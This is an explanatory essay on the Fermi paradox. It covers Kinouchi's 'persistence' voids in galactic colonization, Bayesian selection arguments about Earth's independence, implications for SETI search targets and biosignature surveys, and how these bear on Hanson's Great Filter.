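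Longer voyages would shrink the voids in a different way. Many cells inside a void are easy to settle and stay empty only because a ring of cells that are hard to settle surrounds them. Ships that could cross the ring would soon settle the easy cells, and only the hard ones would stay empty. The stars' motion would have a similar effect.

Colony death makes the voids larger in one sense. A hard cell that loses its colony is as difficult to settle as before, so it may stay empty for a very long time, even though it has been visited.

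Death can still slow the first visits, because cells on the edge of a void are sometimes empty and so make fewer attempts to expand. But with β = 25, halving the number of attempts raises the unvisited share by only about 3 percentage points.

Frequent deaths would have a larger effect. A colony that lasts 100 steps can usually overcome only barriers below about 0.18, so settlers might survive only in patches of easy cells, or die out. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* describes a related 1986 proposal by Ostriker and Turner, in which competition between civilizations slows their expansion and leaves parts of the galaxy unoccupied for about as long as a civilization lasts.

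## What an empty neighbourhood implies for SETI and the Great Filter

Kinouchi argued in 2001 that even if colonists have settled most of the galaxy, it would be no coincidence that they missed the Sun. Societies with little technology, he wrote, do not normally survive contact with more advanced ones. Colonists who reached the Earth would have ended our independent civilization or, if they came earlier, the biosphere that gave rise to it. Only people whose planet the colonists had missed could ask why nobody had come. So if a galactic civilization exists, we should expect to find ourselves in a void, however few stars the voids contain.

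This reasoning requires contact to be fatal, and the only evidence for that is human history. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that settlers might avoid planets with native life, for practical or ethical reasons. An independent civilization could then develop in the middle of a settled region. But if contact is always fatal, colonists must have been absent from Earth for almost all of the four billion years that life has existed here, not just today.

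### Does the galactic civilization exist?

The selection argument shows where we should expect to be if there is a galactic civilization. Whether there is one is a separate question, which Bayes' rule can answer once we choose a starting probability. Let g be the probability we gave to a galactic civilization before considering the Earth's independence, and v the share of habitable planets that lie in voids. If the civilization exists, the Earth had a probability v of staying independent. If it doesn't, the Earth was certain to. The probability of a galactic civilization, given that the Earth is independent, is therefore

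P = gv / (gv + 1 − g)

| Share of planets in voids (v) | P if g = 50% | P if g = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 8.8% | 8% | 44% |
| 28% | 22% | 72% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |

The 8.8% is the minimum for Landis's model at P = 1/3, and the 28% is for the 2018 model after 10 billion years at β = 25. In every row, the Earth's independence makes a galactic civilization less likely. Large voids reduce this effect but can't reverse it.

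One objection is that if the Earth had been colonized, we would not be here to observe it. On this view, we should assume that we are independent observers and ask only how likely each kind of galaxy is to contain any. Suppose an uncolonized galaxy would have 100 independent civilizations on average, and a colonized one with 5% voids would have five. Both are almost certain to have at least one, so the probability of a galactic civilization stays at about 50%. But if the averages are only 0.1 and 0.005, the chances of having at least one are 9.5% and 0.5%, and that probability is 5% again.

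The self-indication assumption instead weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our position. Weights of five and 100 again give a probability of about 5% that the galaxy is colonized. However, this assumes that civilizations arise equally easily in both cases, and a galaxy where they arise easily is more likely to have produced one that colonized it. If they arise 100 times as often in the colonized galaxy, its voids contain five times as many independent civilizations as the entire uncolonized galaxy, and the probability rises to 83%.

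The result is very different if we count ourselves as a random sample of all intelligent beings, including colonists. Nearly everyone in a colonized galaxy is a colonist, so we would be very unlikely to find ourselves independent. If 95% of planets have colonists, one in a million of the remaining planets has a native civilization, and all populations are the same size, the probability of a galactic civilization falls to about 5 in 100 million.

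Philosophers disagree about which of these methods is right. The only one that raised the probability did so because of an added assumption about how easily civilizations arise, not because nobody has visited us.

### Where to search

Kinouchi based his advice to SETI on the clustering of unvisited sites. He added that a civilization that had developed nearby would have had plenty of time to reach us, so he called it "a waste of time and money" to examine neighbouring stars. He recommended looking for radio, laser or neutrino signals from distant stars, and for artificial features in star clusters and nearby galaxies. He warned, however, that any apparent signal would have many possible natural explanations.

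In 2018, Galera and colleagues called the local version of the problem the "Proximal Fermi Paradox". Even if colonists need billions of years to cross the galaxy, those who started close to the Sun should be here by now. Galera and colleagues guessed that the empty region around us has a radius of about 1,000 light-years. At the stellar density that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, that region would contain up to 10 million star systems, less than 0.01% of the galaxy's total.

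Their model gives little support for a void 2,000 light-years across, which is twice the width of the grid they simulated. The three-dimensional estimate for β = 25 was only about 80 light-years across. The difference matters for the advice to SETI because, if the void is that small, the nearest settled stars could be just over 40 light-years away. A transmitter 1,000 light-years away would have to be 625 times as powerful as one at 40 light-years to produce an equally strong signal here.

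The model also weakens the claim that neighbours would have reached us. If barriers are high enough to keep a planet empty for billions of years with colonists all around it, nearby stars could be inhabited even if no one has reached Earth, and a search of them could still succeed.

Galera and colleagues also predicted that planets near the Sun and older than the Earth will show no biosignatures, which are signs of life such as oxygen and methane in an atmosphere. This requires the extra assumption that life usually produces a spreading civilization if it has enough time, so an old living planet nearby would have sent colonists here long ago. Without that assumption, an uncolonized region could still be full of planets with microbes.

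Searches up to 2026 have hardly tested these ideas. Carmona (2026), in *Cellular cosmic isolation when the universe seeds life but civilizations stay silent*, reports that the Breakthrough Listen project found no convincing signals from 97 nearby galaxies at radio frequencies of 1 to 11 gigahertz. These galaxies are among the targets Kinouchi recommended, but only extremely powerful transmitters would be detectable at such distances. Radio searches have covered very little of the range of possible signals. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a 2018 calculation by Wright and others, who compared the effort so far to looking for dolphins in a small pool's worth of seawater. The lack of detected signals from nearby stars is consistent with a void, but it would also be unsurprising if those stars were inhabited.

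The biosignature prediction will have to wait for better telescopes. NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, which is meant to photograph Earth-like planets and analyse their atmospheres, is still at the planning stage, as Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, notes. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, calculated how much such a telescope could tell us. If it examined N suitable planets, could reliably detect life, and found none, astronomers could be 95% confident that the share of planets with life is below

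1 − 0.05^(1/N)

That is 26% for ten planets and 5% for sixty. Finding nothing would fit the 2018 prediction and life being rare everywhere equally well. Finding life on an old planet nearby would be more informative, because it would contradict the prediction. Even then, supporters of the void could still defend it by dropping the assumption that life usually leads to a spreading civilization.

### The Great Filter

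The absence of visitors could also have implications for humanity's future, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (1998). He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that visibly colonizes the universe: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage, and colonization. As far as anyone can see, nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed them all. At least one step must therefore be very improbable, and Hanson called whatever makes it so the Great Filter.

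The filter could consist of several obstacles. Hanson's fuller list has about eleven difficult steps. If each had a one in a hundred chance of success, only one star in 10^22 would pass them all, which is enough to explain why none has.

The filter's location matters because we have passed some steps but not others. Suppose one star in a billion produces a civilization like ours. A trillion such civilizations would have existed, and none would have visibly expanded, so our chance of doing so could hardly be much better than one in a trillion. If instead we are the only civilization ever to reach this stage, the empty sky gives us no reason to expect failure. Hanson therefore regarded evidence of extraterrestrials as probably bad news. For the same reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Haqq-Misra and colleagues quote, hoped that probes would find Mars sterile.

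Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence should not surprise us, because we know so little about the origins of life and intelligence that there was always a substantial chance we would be alone in the galaxy or even the observable universe. They concluded that the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea that our evolution depended on a series of very improbable steps, an idea it describes as a foundation of the Great Filter.

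Persistence offers another way to weaken the argument, although no published work seems to apply Kinouchi's paper to the Great Filter by name. Ćirković (2003), in *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism*, discusses both, but he uses persistence to answer Fermi's question and criticizes Hanson on other grounds, including Hanson's assumption that most intelligent species expand. Haqq-Misra and colleagues come closest. Citing Landis and the 2019 model of moving stars, they note that settlement could bypass the Earth, which would invalidate an assumption behind the usual argument from silence. Applying persistence to the filter is therefore an inference from these separate arguments.

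Suppose that 1,000 civilizations like ours have arisen in the galaxy, and that each has had a 1% chance of colonizing it. If successful colonists reach every star, the probability that nobody has reached Earth is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. An unvisited Earth would then be strong evidence that the chance of success is much lower than 1%. But if half of all planets lie in voids that no colonists can enter, the probability that nobody has reached Earth is about 50%. An unvisited Earth is then only twice as likely in a galaxy where every civilization fails as in one where several succeed.

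Kinouchi's persistence solution weakens the evidence for a filter at any stage, because the absence of visitors was evidence only that some step was improbable, not which one. Finding simple life on Mars would also be less ominous. It could still show that life begins easily, but it would be weaker evidence that something stops civilizations later.

The selection argument also affects future surveys. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that if astronomers find many planets with life but none with signs of technology, the filter is probably close to our stage, perhaps just ahead. But the planets they can examine will mostly be nearby. If Kinouchi is right, an expanding civilization on one of them would have prevented us from existing, so its absence would be weak evidence about how often civilizations succeed in expanding. The survey would be better evidence about civilizations that do not expand,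 because they could exist near us without interfering.

### Different colonists

The 50% figure assumes that every civilization misses the same planets. In his 2009 review, Ćirković objected that Landis's and Kinouchi's explanations both require civilizations to be culturally uniform in how they colonize. An explanation that requires many separate societies to behave alike has many independent causes, and he prefers explanations with few.

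The objection is strongest if the voids result from the colonists' choices. In the example above, about ten of the 1,000 civilizations succeed. If each leaves a different random half of the planets unsettled, the probability that all of them miss the Earth falls from 50% to about 0.7%. It stays near 50% only if the same planets are hard for everyone to settle. The 2018 model does tie its barriers to places, but a single civilization with much better technology could settle the planets the others had missed.

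Hanson expected this kind of civilization to prevail. He argued that competition among colonists favours those who travel quickly and settle wherever they can, and that they would eventually use even "backwater" systems like ours. If a disaster destroyed a colony, others would soon try again. A few ambitious groups would be enough to drive this expansion, even if most of their contemporaries had no interest in it.

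Ćirković also rejects this premise, arguing that life on Earth doesn't imply that civilizations will fill every available niche in the galaxy. Fusion in stars converts less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, and the gravitational fields of dead stars offer at least ten times as much, so an efficient civilization could live for an extremely long time on nearby resources. That would reduce the pressure to fill voids, but it would also reduce the pressure to colonize the galaxy at all, which makes it an awkward defence of Kinouchi's argument.

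### Signs from outside the void

Even a very large void would not block light from beyond it. Ćirković also objected that, whether or not anyone has come here, we should detect signals from outside the empty region or the works of societies a billion years old. A void with a radius of 1,000 light-years would leave more than 99.99% of the galaxy's stars outside it. Light from almost all of them has taken less than 100,000 years to reach us, which is short compared with the age such societies could have reached.

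*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* distinguishes the Fermi paradox from the "Great Silence", the lack of signs of technology elsewhere in the galaxy. Persistence addresses the absence of visitors. Kinouchi wrote that it explained the Great Silence too, but it can explain only the silence from nearby stars. For the rest, he argued that advanced technology is hard to recognize, suggesting that an isolated tribe would mistake satellites for natural objects.

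Hanson thought that large-scale colonization would be easy to recognize. Colonists might surround stars with solar collectors, take stars apart, or rearrange whole galaxies. Yet astronomers have had great success explaining what they see by natural processes, and our galaxy looks much like its neighbours. Ćirković reported in 2009 that astronomers had found no Type III civilizations, which use the energy of an entire galaxy, despite surveying a huge volume of space. A void around the Sun does not explain those results. If civilizations that spread through a galaxy usually transform it, the surveys suggest that such civilizations are rare, and most of Hanson's filter remains.

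Colonists might instead be inconspicuous. Ivliev argues that the most likely form of expansion is a slow spread of small, AI-controlled robotic probes, which would use little energy and be hard to see from a distance. This would answer the objection about visible engineering, but such probes would need so few resources that a civilization could send them to every star within reach. Ivliev estimates that they could fill their region within about 10 million years and would probably have left traces in or near the solar system. He concludes that no old civilization capable of this arose where it could reach us. A defender of Kinouchi would have to suppose that the colonists are hard to detect yet unable to enter the void.

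The earlier calculation can include this second requirement. With even starting odds and voids that cover half the planets, the Earth's independence lowered the probability of a galactic civilization to a third. If astronomers had a 90% chance of detecting such a civilization by now, their failure to detect one lowers the probability further, to about 5%. If they had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 31%. For radio signals, 10% is more realistic than 90% because astronomers have searched so little. The chance of detection would be far higher for a civilization that had rebuilt much of the galaxy.
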